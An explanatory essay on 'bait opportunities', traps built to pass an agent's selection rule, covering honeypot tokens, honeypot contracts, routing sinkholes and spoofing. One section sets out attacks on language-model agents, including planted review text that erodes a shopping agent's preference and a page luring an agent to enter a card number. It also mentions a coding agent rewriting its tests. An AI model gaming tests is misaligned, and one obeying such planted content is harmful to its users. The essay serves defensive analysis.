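# Bait opportunities that turn an agent's own goal pursuit against it

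## What a bait opportunity is and how it catches an agent

A bait opportunity is a trap that an adversary builds to look like a chance for an agent to reach its goal. It hides a condition that harms the agent or its user. An agent here is any system that chooses actions to reach a goal, from a fixed trading program to a language model that browses the web and buys things for someone. The adversary builds an option that passes the agent's selection rule, which is the test it uses to pick among options, such as highest simulated profit or lowest price. The agent's goal and instructions stay the same, and nothing inside it has to break for the trap to work.

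Trading bots on blockchains are the clearest example. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (2022) describes sniper bots, programs that buy a new token within seconds of its listing. They aim to buy at the opening price and sell after later buyers push it up. Suppose a bot spends 1 BNB (the currency of the BNB Smart Chain blockchain) on a newly listed token, and other traders then spend 9 BNB on it. Under the exchange's price formula, the bot's tokens should now sell for about 3.08 BNB. But the bot cannot sell them, because the token's program accepts sales only from addresses on a list made by its creator, and the bot's address is not on it.

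| | What the bot's rule counts on | What the bot gets |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | pays 1 BNB | pays 1 BNB |
| Sale after the price rises | receives 3.08 BNB | receives nothing, because the sale fails |
| Result | gains 2.08 BNB | loses 1 BNB |

Huynh, Dau and colleagues (2023) called such tokens Trapdoors in *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams*, though the more common name is honeypot token. They wrote that the tokens target novice investors and trading bots, neither of which can understand much of the code.

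*Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, VAULT. On October 11, 2022, its creator put 10 BNB and 120,000 VAULT up for trading, added four friendly addresses to the permitted list, and made thirty small trades to make the token look busy and sellable. A Telegram channel then announced the token. Thirty-three addresses paid a total of about $1,589 and received no tokens. The friendly addresses drove the price up and sold, and the channel posted a chart advertising a 2,000% rise. About four hours after the announcement, the creator took everything out.

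VAULT's buyers were followers of the channel, not bots. The evidence on bots comes from a related fraud, in which the creator lists a token and later withdraws the money buyers have put in, whether or not the token itself blocks sales. *Token Spammers* flagged 130 addresses on BNB Smart Chain as probable sniper bots. They made up only 0.05% of the addresses trading in markets showing this pattern, but had traded in 86.5% of those markets.

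### The four parts

A bait opportunity consists of a visible signal, a selection rule that the signal satisfies, a hidden condition, and a moment when the adversary collects. For the sniper bot, the signal is a new market with real money in it, and the rule is to buy whatever has just listed before anyone else does. The hidden condition is that only addresses on a certain list may sell. The creator collects by withdrawing the money, including the bot's 1 BNB.

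The more the agent's rule checks, the more work the adversary must do. People look for signs of activity in a market, so VAULT's creator had to fake thirty trades. Sniper bots don't need to see such activity, and if a bot checks only whether a token is new, any new token will bait it. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* found many scams that succeeded without fake trading or borrowed names, and conjectured that indiscriminate buying by bots was one reason. Scams with fake trading had larger average gains (0.25 BNB against 0.11 on BNB Smart Chain), but they made a profit just as often as scams without it.

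Honeypot contracts have the same parts, but unlike honeypot tokens, they catch people who can read code. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds, and some have bugs that let a stranger empty them. Honeypot contracts, which Torres, Steichen and State studied in *The Art of The Scam* (2019), only seem to have such a bug. The signal is a visible flaw in a contract that holds money. The would-be thief's rule is to attack wherever the code appears to pay out more than the attack costs. A second, hidden flaw traps the payment that the attack requires, and the creator later withdraws both the bait and the payment.

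An agent's exposure is the most that it or its user can lose by taking an option, and it varies widely between traps. The sniper bot can lose only what it paid, but a bot that has given a hostile contract standing permission to move its funds can lose everything the permission covers, even if the trade that led to it was small.

Ordinary bad luck is not a bait opportunity. For example, a token that anyone can sell has no hidden condition, even if it loses value because nobody wants it.

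### Prompt injection and reward hacking

Unlike prompt injection, a bait opportunity need not contain any instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines prompt injection, the subject of much of the writing on attacks against AI agents, as instructions that an attacker places in external content so that the model does something its user never requested. *AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two for AI agents that do security work. In prompt injection, the attacker's instruction conflicts with the user's. A fake test result or a decoy web address instead changes which evidence the agent trusts, while leaving its task and success criterion unchanged.

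An attacker can also shift an agent's goal without giving it any commands. *AgentLAB* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose operator has told it to favour cheap products. Text planted in product descriptions and reviews gradually weakens that preference as the agent moves from page to page. Bait would leave the preference unchanged and show the agent a bargain that contains a trap.

A filter that searches incoming text for commands will miss a pure bait, which contains none. OpenAI acknowledges that even detecting a well-developed injection amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

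The line between bait and prompt injection is blurry. In an example from *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an agent is filling in a customer survey when the page offers entry to a prize draw and asks for a bank card number. The paper classes this as social engineering (manipulation by persuasion rather than by technical means) and separates it from prompt injection. Yet one of its sample lures, "Finish the following step to receive double rewards", is both an offer and an order. MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of security techniques, puts misleading buttons and prompt-like language under one heading, *AI Agent Clickbait*. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection itself a type of social engineering.

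An instruction on a page isn't enough to show that the page is an injection, because honest pages contain plenty of instructions. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to injection, describes a site that asks for the code it has just sent to the user's inbox. A better test is to remove the instruction and ask whether the agent would still choose the option under its own rule. The page is bait if the prize alone would have drawn the survey agent in, and injection if the agent typed the card number only because the page told it to. Some pages will work by either means.

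Reward hacking is easier to distinguish from bait. In reward hacking, the agent exploits a badly specified goal, as when a coding agent scored on passing tests rewrites the tests. It doesn't require an adversary, and the agent succeeds by its own measure. An agent that takes bait fails at its goal, even though that goal may be well specified.

### How trading on a blockchain works

A blockchain is a shared record of accounts and programs that many computers keep synchronised. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain that runs these programs, called smart contracts, and BNB Smart Chain runs the same kind of code. A token is a smart contract that records who owns how much. Most tokens follow a standard, ERC-20 on Ethereum, which fixes the names of the functions a token must offer, such as "transfer" and "approve". Cernera and colleagues stress that the standard does not fix the code behind those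 names. A creator can write a transfer function that works for some addresses and fails for the rest, and other programs will still treat it as an ordinary token.

Many such tokens trade through an exchange pool, a contract that holds reserves of two assets and swaps one for the other. Uniswap V2, a widely copied exchange, keeps the product of the two reserves constant. If the pool holds $x$ of one asset and $y$ of the other, a trader who pays in $\Delta x$ receives the $\Delta y$ that satisfies

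$$(x + \Delta x)(y - \Delta y) = xy.$$

Each purchase therefore makes the token scarcer in the pool and more expensive for the next buyer. The sniper bot's figure of 3.08 BNB comes from applying this formula to VAULT's pool, which opened with 10 BNB and 120,000 tokens, a product of 1,200,000. The bot's 1 BNB raises the BNB reserve to 11, which leaves about 109,091 tokens in the pool and gives the bot 10,909. Another 9 BNB of purchases brings the reserves to 20 BNB and 60,000 tokens, at four times the opening price. Selling 10,909 tokens into that pool would return 20 − 1,200,000/70,909, or about 3.08 BNB, minus a small fee. The formula describes the pool correctly but doesn't account for whether the token's contract will allow the sale.

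Trades also do not take effect immediately. A new transaction goes out to the network and waits in a queue, called the mempool, until a validator (one of the computers that assemble new blocks) includes it in a block, as ethereum.org's page *Transactions* describes. Anyone can watch the public queue, and a higher fee usually gets a transaction included sooner. People can therefore profit by choosing, inserting or reordering transactions. This profit is called maximal extractable value (MEV), and the people and firms whose bots look for it are called searchers.

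One way to earn it is the sandwich trade. Suppose a searcher's bot spots a pending order to spend 2 BNB in VAULT's opening pool, and everyone can sell. Without interference, the sender would get 20,000 tokens. The bot buys first with 1 BNB, which raises the price, so the sender gets only about 16,783 tokens. The bot then immediately sells its own tokens for about 1.37 BNB. Its gain of about 0.37 BNB, before fees, comes out of the other trader's purchase. But the bot has to hold the tokens briefly, and if the contract blocked its sale, it would be left holding them.

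Searchers guard against surprises by simulation: they run a transaction on a copy of the blockchain's state and look at the result before sending it. For some bots this is the whole selection rule. Ethereum.org's page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* describes generalized frontrunners, which copy any promising transaction from the queue, replace the sender's address with their own and run it locally. If the copy makes money, they send it with a higher fee so that it lands first. They need no idea of why it makes money. (Searchers who fear being copied can send transactions to validators privately, through services such as Flashbots.)

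A simulation covers only the steps and timing that someone chose. Cernera and colleagues built a checker that buys a token on a copy of the blockchain and then tries to sell it. When the checker tried to sell immediately, 1,095 of the 2,121 tokens in their collection failed. When it waited ten seconds, another 191 failed, because those contracts allow a quick resale but block sales after that.

To sell a token, a trader must also sign a token approval, because an exchange cannot take tokens from a wallet without permission. The approval gives a named contract standing permission to move up to a set amount of that token. Ethereum.org's guide *How to revoke token access* warns that approvals have no expiry date and can still be used years later. Many projects ask for an unlimited amount, which spares the user repeated requests and fees but means that one careless approval can expose a wallet's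 entire balance of that token.

### How a language-model agent reads, decides and acts

A sniper bot follows a rule that fits in one sentence, and anyone can read it in the open-source versions. An agent built on a language model instead runs in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A surrounding program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the program carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model gives a final answer.

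Everything the agent learns about the world therefore arrives as more text in the same prompt. Labels mark where each piece came from, and in Codex they also rank how much weight it should carry, but they can't show whether the text is honest. Golinelli and colleagues call this trust boundary "only syntactic", meaning that the model still has to judge from the meaning which content has authority and which may come from an attacker. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's request or the standing instructions. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that indirect injection only requires the agent to fetch the planted content during its work, and the same is true of a planted bargain.

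Nobody has written down a language model agent's selection rule. Part of it comes from the request ("find the cheapest flight") and the rest from training, so whoever builds the bait has to guess the rule or find it by trial and error. Unlike the sniper bot, the agent can also consider why an offer exists.

Two questions recur throughout the history of these traps. How do adversaries build a signal that satisfies an agent's rule while keeping the harmful condition outside what the rule checks? And can an agent treat an opportunity's attractiveness as a warning?

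The second is hard because real windfalls exist. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* links to a transaction in which a searcher turned 1,000 ETH (Ethereum's currency) into 1,045 by buying on one exchange and selling on another, in a single step that either completes in full or does not happen. A bot trained to avoid anything that good would have missed it. But the same page reports that searchers may pay 90% or more of their revenue in fees to win the best-known trades. With that much competition, a large unclaimed profit needs some explanation, and how strongly it suggests a trap depends on how common traps are among offers that good.

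## Early theory and early traps in markets and networks, 1970 to 2016

A buyer who cannot inspect a used car can still learn something from its owner's willingness to sell. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) models this ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Each owner knows the quality of their own car, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and values the car at that number. Buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality, so for every car there is a price that would leave both sides better off. But buyers can't see the quality. If the price is 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. These cars have an average quality of 0.5, so a buyer who pays 1 can expect only 0.75 of value. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the owners of the better cars in that group then decide not to sell. At any price $p$ up to 2, the cars on offer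 have an average quality of $p/2$ and are worth $3p/4$ to buyers on average, so nobody buys.

In Akerlof's used-car market, an apparent bargain is a sign of a bad car, because only owners of bad cars would accept a low price. Economists call this adverse selection.

The sellers in the model only keep quiet about what they know, but Akerlof also mentioned sellers who go further. Shoppers in Indian bazaars had to pick stones out of their rice because someone had deliberately added stones of the same colour and shape as the grains. Shoppers chose rice by looking at it, so the stones passed inspection. Akerlof argued that the main loss from such dishonesty is the honest trade that never happens, rather than the money that cheated buyers lose. An agent that learns to distrust good offers can cause the same kind of loss through false refusals, in which it declines legitimate opportunities because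 it mistakes them for traps.

### What another trader's willingness reveals

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked what a grain trader should do with a private report on the state of the crop. Suppose everyone has already made the trades they want for ordinary reasons, such as insuring a harvest. The only remaining reason to trade on the report is the hope of winning a bet, and someone else's willingness to take the other side is evidence that the bet is a bad one.

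Their worked example shows how much this evidence can matter. Two traders consider an even one-dollar bet, which the first wins if A happens and the second wins if B happens. There are five possible clues, and both traders know the probability of each combination of clue and outcome.

| Clue | Chance of this clue and A | Chance of this clue and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
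| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Neither trader sees the clue exactly. The first can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and the second can't tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. If the clue is 3, both like the bet. The first knows only that the clue is 3 or 4, which makes A twice as likely as B, while the second knows only that it is 2 or 3, which makes B twice as likely as A.

Now suppose each trader also considers why the other is willing to bet. If the clue were 5, the first trader would know it and refuse, since B is then four times as likely as A. So if the second trader sees "4 or 5" and the first accepts, the clue must be 4, where A is three times as likely as B, and the second should refuse. The first trader can work this out too. If the first sees "3 or 4" and the second is willing to bet, the clue must be 3, where the odds are even. Learning that the second trader accepts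 therefore lowers the first trader's chance of winning from two thirds to a half, and anyone with a slight dislike of risk should decline.

This reasoning fails if a trader asks only whether the other side, judging by its own information, would want the bet. In the example, the answer is yes for both 3 and 4, so the first trader learns nothing and bets. The bet starts to look bad only once the first trader considers how the second trader is reasoning about the first.

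Milgrom and Stokey proved more generally that traders who dislike risk and agree on how to interpret evidence will never trade on private information alone if it is common knowledge that the trade is acceptable to all of them (each knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on). The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian who would not join any club that would have him as a member.

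The theorem assumes away most of the reasons people trade, such as needing cash, wanting insurance, or liking the goods. The inference from someone's willingness to trade also requires a person who chose to make the offer. When two exchange pools have different prices for the same token, the gap is usually a side effect of other people's trades. Nobody chose to offer it to the bot that finds it, so there is no one whose willingness the bot should treat as a warning. An adversary who plants a price gap relies on the bot treating it as one of these accidental gaps.

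### Disappointment without an adversary

An option can be worse than it looks even when no adversary is involved. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average. An option often ranks first partly because its estimate happened to be too high.

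Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is off by a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets nothing. The effect shrinks when the options differ in value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. After a reader noticed a mistake in their simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. If the true values are one unit apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and is still disappointed by 0.54 on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.

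The overestimate grows with the number of options. If all options are equally valuable and their estimates have errors of the same size, the highest of 30 estimates is too high by about 2.0 standard deviations on average, and the highest of 1,000 by about 3.2. An agent that scans thousands of offers and takes the one it rates highest will therefore tend to overestimate its value, even if every offer is honest.

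Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to pull each estimate towards the typical value for options of its kind, and to pull noisier estimates further. For example, if true values and errors are equally spread out, an option that looks 4 units better than average is probably only about 2 units better. This corrects the agent's expectations but does little against bait. When all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction shrinks them in proportion, so the option that looked best still looks best. The method also treats errors as accidents, whereas an adversary chooses the error and can make it as large as the agent's rule will accept.

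### How much a good offer should raise suspicion

The size of the warning depends on three quantities. Let $\pi$ be the share of traps among all offers, $a$ the share of traps that show some attractive feature, and $b$ the share of honest offers that show it. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an offer with the feature is a trap:

$$P(\text{trap} \mid \text{feature}) = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}.$$

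Suppose 2% of offers are traps, and half of the traps but only 1% of the honest offers show a return above 5%. Out of 10,000 offers, 200 are traps and 9,800 are honest. 100 of the traps and 98 of the honest offers show the high return, so an offer with a high return has about a 50% chance of being a trap, up from 2% for all offers.

This defence works only while traps look different from honest offers. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and redesigns the trap around it, can offer high returns in fewer traps.

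| Traps that show a return above 5% | Number among 10,000 offers | Honest offers that show it | Chance that such an offer is a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 98 | about 50% |
| 10% | 20 | 98 | about 17% |
| 1% | 2 | 98 | 2% |

In the last row, the traps' returns match the honest returns exactly, so a high return carries no information and the agent is left with the 2% it started with.

A trap that copies ordinary offers is chosen less often, though. Suppose an agent picks the most profitable of fifty offers, one of which is a trap. If the trap promises a spectacular return, the agent will pick it almost every time. If its return varies in the same way as the others, the agent will pick it about one time in fifty. Suspicion can therefore reduce an agent's losses even if the agent never identifies a trap, because it forces attackers to make their bait less attractive.

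The number of honest high returns matters as much as the attackers' behaviour. If competition among searchers removed 90% of the honest high returns in this example, only about 10 would remain beside the 100 traps, and the chance that a high return is a trap would rise to 91%. An agent has to estimate all these numbers from experience, and last month's traps may be of little use in predicting this month's.

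### Weighing the gain against the exposure

Knowing the chance of a trap doesn't settle whether to accept. If an honest offer brings a gain $g$, a trap costs the full exposure $L$, and the chance of a trap is $p$, then accepting is worthwhile on average only if $(1-p)g$ is greater than $pL$. Rearranged, the agent should accept only if

$$p < \frac{g}{g+L}.$$

For a gain of 5 against a loss of 100, the highest acceptable chance of a trap is 5/105, or 4.8%. An offer with a 2% chance of being a trap passes, with an average profit of 2.9, while one with a 50% chance fails badly. In the example above, refusing every return over 5% would save the agent 100 losses of 100 each, or 10,000 in all, and would cost it 98 gains of 5, or 490. The rule is well worth using even though it rejects nearly as many good offers as traps.

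The attacker can make the same calculation. In the same example, if fewer than about 2.5% of traps show a high return, the chance that a high return is a trap falls below 4.8%. The agent should then go back to accepting high returns, although it will occasionally lose 100.

The amount an agent could lose often matters more than how suspicious an offer looks. If the trade could cost the agent 1,000 instead of 100, the limit would drop to 0.5%, and the agent should refuse even an offer with no suspicious features, because 2% of all offers are traps. If the agent could cap its loss at 10, for instance by approving a contract to move only that much, the limit would rise to 33%. The cap limits the loss even if the agent doesn't recognise the trap. The draining of the JaredFromSubway trading bot in June 2026 later provided a real exposure figure for the formula.

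The rule also helps explain why sniper bots buy new tokens almost blindly. The bot in the earlier example stood to gain 2.08 BNB and could lose only the 1 BNB it paid. If every honest listing paid that well, the bot should keep buying until traps made up about two thirds of new tokens. Honest listings surely pay less on average, but buying indiscriminately can still be reasonable when each loss is small and fixed and an occasional gain is large.

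All this assumes that the agent cares only about averages. An agent that would be ruined by a single loss should set a stricter limit. A larger offered gain raises the limit, since there is more to win, but it may also raise the chance of a trap. Going from a gain of 5 to a gain of 20 lifts the limit from 4.8% to 16.7%. If the chance of a trap rises from 2% to 50% at the same time, it goes from below the limit to far above it.

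### Why some traps look implausible

Many scams are absurd, which is odd if attackers gain by making their bait look ordinary. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) looked at emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune in return for advance payments. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named a different West African country, even though "Nigerian scam" was by then a stock phrase.

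Herley's explanation is that scammers have false positives too. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long correspondence that takes real work. That work is wasted on people who keep replying but never pay. A ridiculous story repels almost everyone who would eventually have seen through it and leaves the few who might pay.

The mathematics is the acceptance rule from the other side. If a successful attack earns the scammer a net $G$ and a failed one costs $C$, attacking everybody pays only if the share of people who would pay up is greater than

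$$\frac{C}{G+C}.$$

If 1% of people would pay, a scammer who pursues everyone needs a success to earn at least 99 times what a failure costs to break even. Below that level, the scammer has to be selective. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the scammer can rank a random good target above a random bad one 90% of the time. When one person in ten is a good target, the scammer profits most by pursuing about 82% of the good targets. When one in a hundred is, the figure drops to 34%, because pursuing more would waste too much effort on bad targets. The scammer ends up with about 24 times fewer victims, although good targets are only 10 times rarer.

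Herley therefore proposed adding fake victims as a defence. Hobbyists known as scam-baiters already did this by luring scammers into long, pointless conversations. Since the number of victims falls much faster than the share of good targets, a modest number of plausible fakes could disproportionately reduce the scammer's profits.

The evidence for the explanation is thin. Herley counted what the emails said but did not compare how much different wordings earned. Scammers who copied each other's templates would produce the same counts.

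Still, the argument implies that the creator of an automated trap has no reason to put anyone off. The creator of a honeypot token does no extra work for each bot that buys it, so $C$ is close to zero. Herley treats bulk spam the same way, because an attacker gains nothing from restraint when attacks are free and some victims pay. The clumsy, implausible stories that people learn to associate with scams may be a product of the work of corresponding by hand, so an agent shouldn't expect them from a trap that collects automatically.

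### Routes that attract traffic

Wireless networks gave adversaries an early chance to bait machines. In many of these networks, devices relay each other's messages, and each device picks the neighbour that offers the best route. Devices learn about routes mostly from one another's announcements, so a device that announces a better route than any other will receive the traffic. This makes poisoned routing possible, in which an adversary makes a harmful path look best to whatever system chooses among paths. The tactic has since reappeared in AI agents' choice of tools and in the routing of trades.

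In *Secure Routing in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2003), Karlof and Wagner described a sinkhole attack on networks of small sensors that relay their readings to a central base station. An adversary takes over one sensor and makes it look especially attractive to the routing algorithm, for example by announcing an extremely good route to the base station. Neighbouring sensors start sending their messages through it and advertise the route to their own neighbours, so the adversary can attract traffic from several hops away. Sensor networks are particularly vulnerable because all messages have the same destination, so a single attractive route can draw traffic from many sensors.

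The adversary can then read, alter or drop the messages. A node that drops every message is called a black hole. Neighbouring nodes may treat it as failed and look for another route, so it is safer for the adversary to drop only the messages from a few chosen sensors and deliver the rest. Karlof and Wagner call this selective forwarding.

Some routing protocols test a route by asking for confirmation from the far end. An adversary with a laptop and a strong transmitter can pass that test without faking anything, because the laptop reaches the base station in a single hop and the route really is excellent. The hidden condition is what the adversary will do with the messages, which no measurement of speed or reliability will reveal in advance.

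Karlof and Wagner considered sinkholes very hard to defend against. Encryption with a shared key keeps outsiders from joining the network but doesn't stop an attack from a sensor that already holds the key. Claims about remaining battery power or reliability are hard to check. The number of hops to the base station is easier to check, but two cooperating adversaries can fake it by relaying messages over a private link.

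### Treating a fresh route as a warning

A later group of defences used the attractiveness of a route as evidence against it. They were designed for AODV, a routing protocol for networks of moving devices. A device that needs a route broadcasts a request. Any device that knows a recent enough route can reply, and its reply includes a sequence number that shows how fresh the route is. The requesting device chooses the route with the highest number and breaks ties by choosing the one with the fewest hops. A black hole is a malicious device that answers every request immediately with an inflated number. The requesting device then ignores the genuine replies and sends its data to the attacker.

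Kurosawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Blackhole Attack on AODV-based Mobile Ad Hoc Networks*, proposed detecting the attack as a departure from normal behaviour. Earlier detectors defined normal behaviour from a fixed set of training data, but that definition soon goes out of date in a network whose devices keep moving. Kurosawa and colleagues therefore kept updating it.

*DPRAODV* (Raj and Swadas, 2009) builds a full defence on the same idea. Each device sets a threshold based on the average amount by which the sequence numbers in incoming replies exceed those it has on record. If a reply's number is above the threshold, the device refuses the route, blacklists the sender and sends an alarm to its neighbours, which then also ignore that sender.

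They tested this in ns-2, a standard network simulator. Between 10 and 70 devices moved around an 800 by 800 metre area for 1,000 simulated seconds, with five sending data and one acting as a black hole. The attacker added a random number between 15 and 200 to the sequence number in each request. As the number of devices varied, the defended network delivered 80 to 85% more of its data than ordinary AODV did under attack. As the amount of traffic varied, the improvement was about 60%. When the devices moved at different speeds, delivery stayed within 4 or 5% of its normal level. The alarms slightly increased the network's overhead.

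Raj and Swadas gave no false alarm rate, which is a serious gap. They criticised earlier anomaly detectors for raising too many false alarms, but a threshold based on an average will tend to catch some honest replies, because some honest values always lie above the average. False alarms are also harmful in their design, because the whole neighbourhood then ignores the accused device. The high delivery rate in their simulations suggests that the network did not exclude too many useful devices, but it doesn't show how many. Some later designs recheck blacklisted devices by broadcasting dummy requests from time to time.

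A hostile device could also exploit alarms by accusing honest devices. Karlof and Wagner had already pointed out that schemes in which devices report and punish each other are vulnerable to blackmail.

The simulated attacker was also crude. It made no attempt to stay below the threshold, and it inflated its sequence numbers so much that it was easy to catch. Researchers later described "smart" black holes that predict a plausible sequence number and claim it. A threshold alone won't catch these, but devices can catch some of them by comparing information with their neighbours.

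AODV also shows a weakness in the argument that suspicion forces attackers to settle for less. A trap that copies the spread of fifty honest offers wins one time in fifty, but an attacker who can predict those offers only needs to beat the best of them by one. If the honest offers are close together and the agent always takes the highest, the trap can win every time while looking almost exactly like the others.

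### Trading programs with predictable reactions

Stock and futures exchanges had the same problem once programs did much of the trading. In 2007 and 2008, two Norwegian day traders noticed that a program run by an American market maker (a firm that continually offers to buy and sell) raised its price for thinly traded shares in Oslo by a similar step after each purchase, whatever its size. If such a program started at 100 and added 1 after every purchase, someone who already held 1,000 shares could buy ten tiny lots to push the price towards 110, then sell the program the whole holding near the top.

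The program's rule made sense in ordinary markets, where a purchase is a sign that someone thinks the price is too low, but it gave a purchase of any size the same weight. An Oslo court convicted the two traders of market manipulation in 2010, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012. Their trades were all real, and they had paid for every share at a price the program had offered. The firm could have stopped them at any time by making the price depend on the size of the trade.

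Spoofing uses orders that the trader does not want filled. On a futures exchange, traders post orders to buy or sell at stated prices, everyone can see the quantity posted at each price, and traders can cancel their orders until someone accepts them. A spoofer who wants to buy ten contracts slightly below the current price posts a small buy order at that price, and then several very large sell orders. Other traders' programs predict from the large orders that the price is about to fall, and one of them sells to the spoofer. Once the small order fills, the spoofer cancels the large ones within a fraction of a second. The spoofer can then post a small sell order and large buy orders to sell the ten contracts at a slightly higher price.

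This closely fits the pattern of a bait opportunity. The signal is a large supply, the selection rule is to sell before an expected price fall, and the hidden condition is that the supply will vanish before anyone can buy it. The small order that the victim accepts is genuine, but the orders around it are deceptive.

The United States banned spoofing in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, which defined it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. In 2011, the futures trader Michael Coscia used two custom programs to post and cancel large orders within milliseconds, and made about $1.4 million in under three months. In November 2015 he became the first person convicted by a jury under the ban, and in July 2016 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

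A spoofer differs from an ordinary trader in intent, which a trading program can't observe. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, because they have to adjust their prices whenever the market moves, so a single cancelled order is only weak evidence of spoofing. Prosecutors could examine thousands of Coscia's orders together, along with the instructions he had given his programmer, while the programs trading against him had only the orders themselves and a fraction of a second to react.

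## Contracts and tokens built to trap buyers and thieves, 2017 to 2026

The earliest honeypot contract that Torres and colleagues found dates from January 2017. Like the hundreds that followed, it appeared to let visitors steal its money. Schmidt (2018), in *Smart Contract Honeypots for Profit (and probably Fun)*, noted that these contracts almost always looked like a beginner's work.

The contracts' amateurish look explained why the money was still there. It was plausible that the author had been careless, because Ethereum was full of buggy contracts. Thefts from the DAO in 2016 and the Parity wallet in 2017 had together cost the owners more than $400 million.

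The trap also depended on the victim's skill, because people who couldn't read code would see nothing to steal. Those who could read it found a flaw, worked out how to exploit it, and then had little reason to look for another. HackerNoon (2018) proposed calling the contracts "mousetraps", because honeypots in ordinary computer security are meant to detect intruders, while these were meant to take money from the less skilful ones.

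Some honeypots also caught people who weren't trying to steal. These looked like simple lotteries, and Torres and colleagues pointed out that a person could lose money in one while believing it was a fair game.

### Eight ways to hide the second flaw

Torres and colleagues collected 24 honeypots that people had discussed online and sorted them by where the deception took place. Some relied on the Ethereum virtual machine, the system that runs the contracts. Others relied on the compiler, which translates the code people write into code the machine can run. The rest exploited gaps in the information on Etherscan, the website most people use to inspect contracts. The last column of the table shows how many contracts of each type their detection tool later flagged.

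| Level | Technique | What the visitor misses | Contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | Balance disorder | The visitor's payment raises the balance that it has to match | 22 |
| Compiler | Inheritance disorder | Two variables called "owner" are separate, and the visitor takes over the useless one | 75 |
| Compiler | Skip empty string literal | A compiler bug sends the payout to the creator | 11 |
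| Compiler | Type deduction overflow | A counter is too small for the sum, so the payout is almost nothing | 5 |
| Compiler | Uninitialised struct | Recording the visitor's bet overwrites the winning number | 80 |
| Etherscan | Hidden state update | The creator has already closed the loophole in a transaction that the site doesn't list | 382 |
| Etherscan | Hidden transfer | The decisive code is far off the right-hand edge of the screen | 14 |
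| Etherscan | Straw man contract | The contract relies on a different helper program from the one on display | 101 |

In the published example of a balance disorder, the contract appears to pay its whole balance, plus a refund, to anyone who sends at least as much as it holds. If it holds 1 ether, a visitor who sends 1 ether expects to get 2 back. But Ethereum adds a payment to a contract's balance before running the contract's code, so the code compares the payment of 1 with a balance of 2. The balance always exceeds the payment by the amount the contract held beforehand, so the condition is never met and the payment stays in the contract.

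The uninitialised struct example is a guessing game. Players bet at least 0.1 ether on a number from 1 to 10, and a correct guess wins everything in the contract. The code marks the winning number as "private", but everything stored on a blockchain is public, so a knowledgeable visitor can look it up before betting. When the contract records the bet, a quirk of the compiler makes it write the player's address over the winning number, so the number the visitor looked up no longer wins. A random guess would lose too, but only someone who could read the stored number had reason to feel sure of winning.

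The hidden transfer example seems to have a withdrawal function that pays anyone who calls it. Etherscan's source code box didn't wrap long lines at the time, so the creator used a long run of spaces to push out of view a command that stops the withdrawal for everyone but the creator. The command also checked how many blocks the blockchain had. Ethereum's test networks, where people can try out programs with worthless money, had far fewer blocks than the real chain, so the contract paid out there as promised. A careful visitor who rehearsed the theft on a test network would have been reassured.

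### HoneyBadger

Torres and colleagues built HoneyBadger, a tool that finds these contracts automatically. It uses symbolic execution, which traces the possible paths through a program using placeholders instead of actual numbers. For each path, it works out the conditions the inputs must meet, and a solver checks whether any input could meet them all.

Most tools of this kind throw away impossible paths to save time, but HoneyBadger keeps them because the payout that a victim expects is often on one. To detect a balance disorder, for example, it looks for a transfer of the contract's entire balance plus the visitor's payment on a path that can never run. The other seven techniques each have their own rule. Before applying the rules, the tool discards any contract that can't both receive and send money, since a honeypot must do both.

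The researchers ran HoneyBadger on 2,019,434 contracts created between August 2015 and October 2018. Most were copies, which left 151,935 distinct programs, and about a third of those could both receive and pay out money. The tool flagged 460 programs, or 690 contracts counting copies. Source code was available for 323 of the flagged programs, and a manual check confirmed 282 of them (87%) as honeypots. Nobody checked the other 137. The 87% does not measure how many honeypots the tool missed, and the tool can find only the eight techniques it has rules for.

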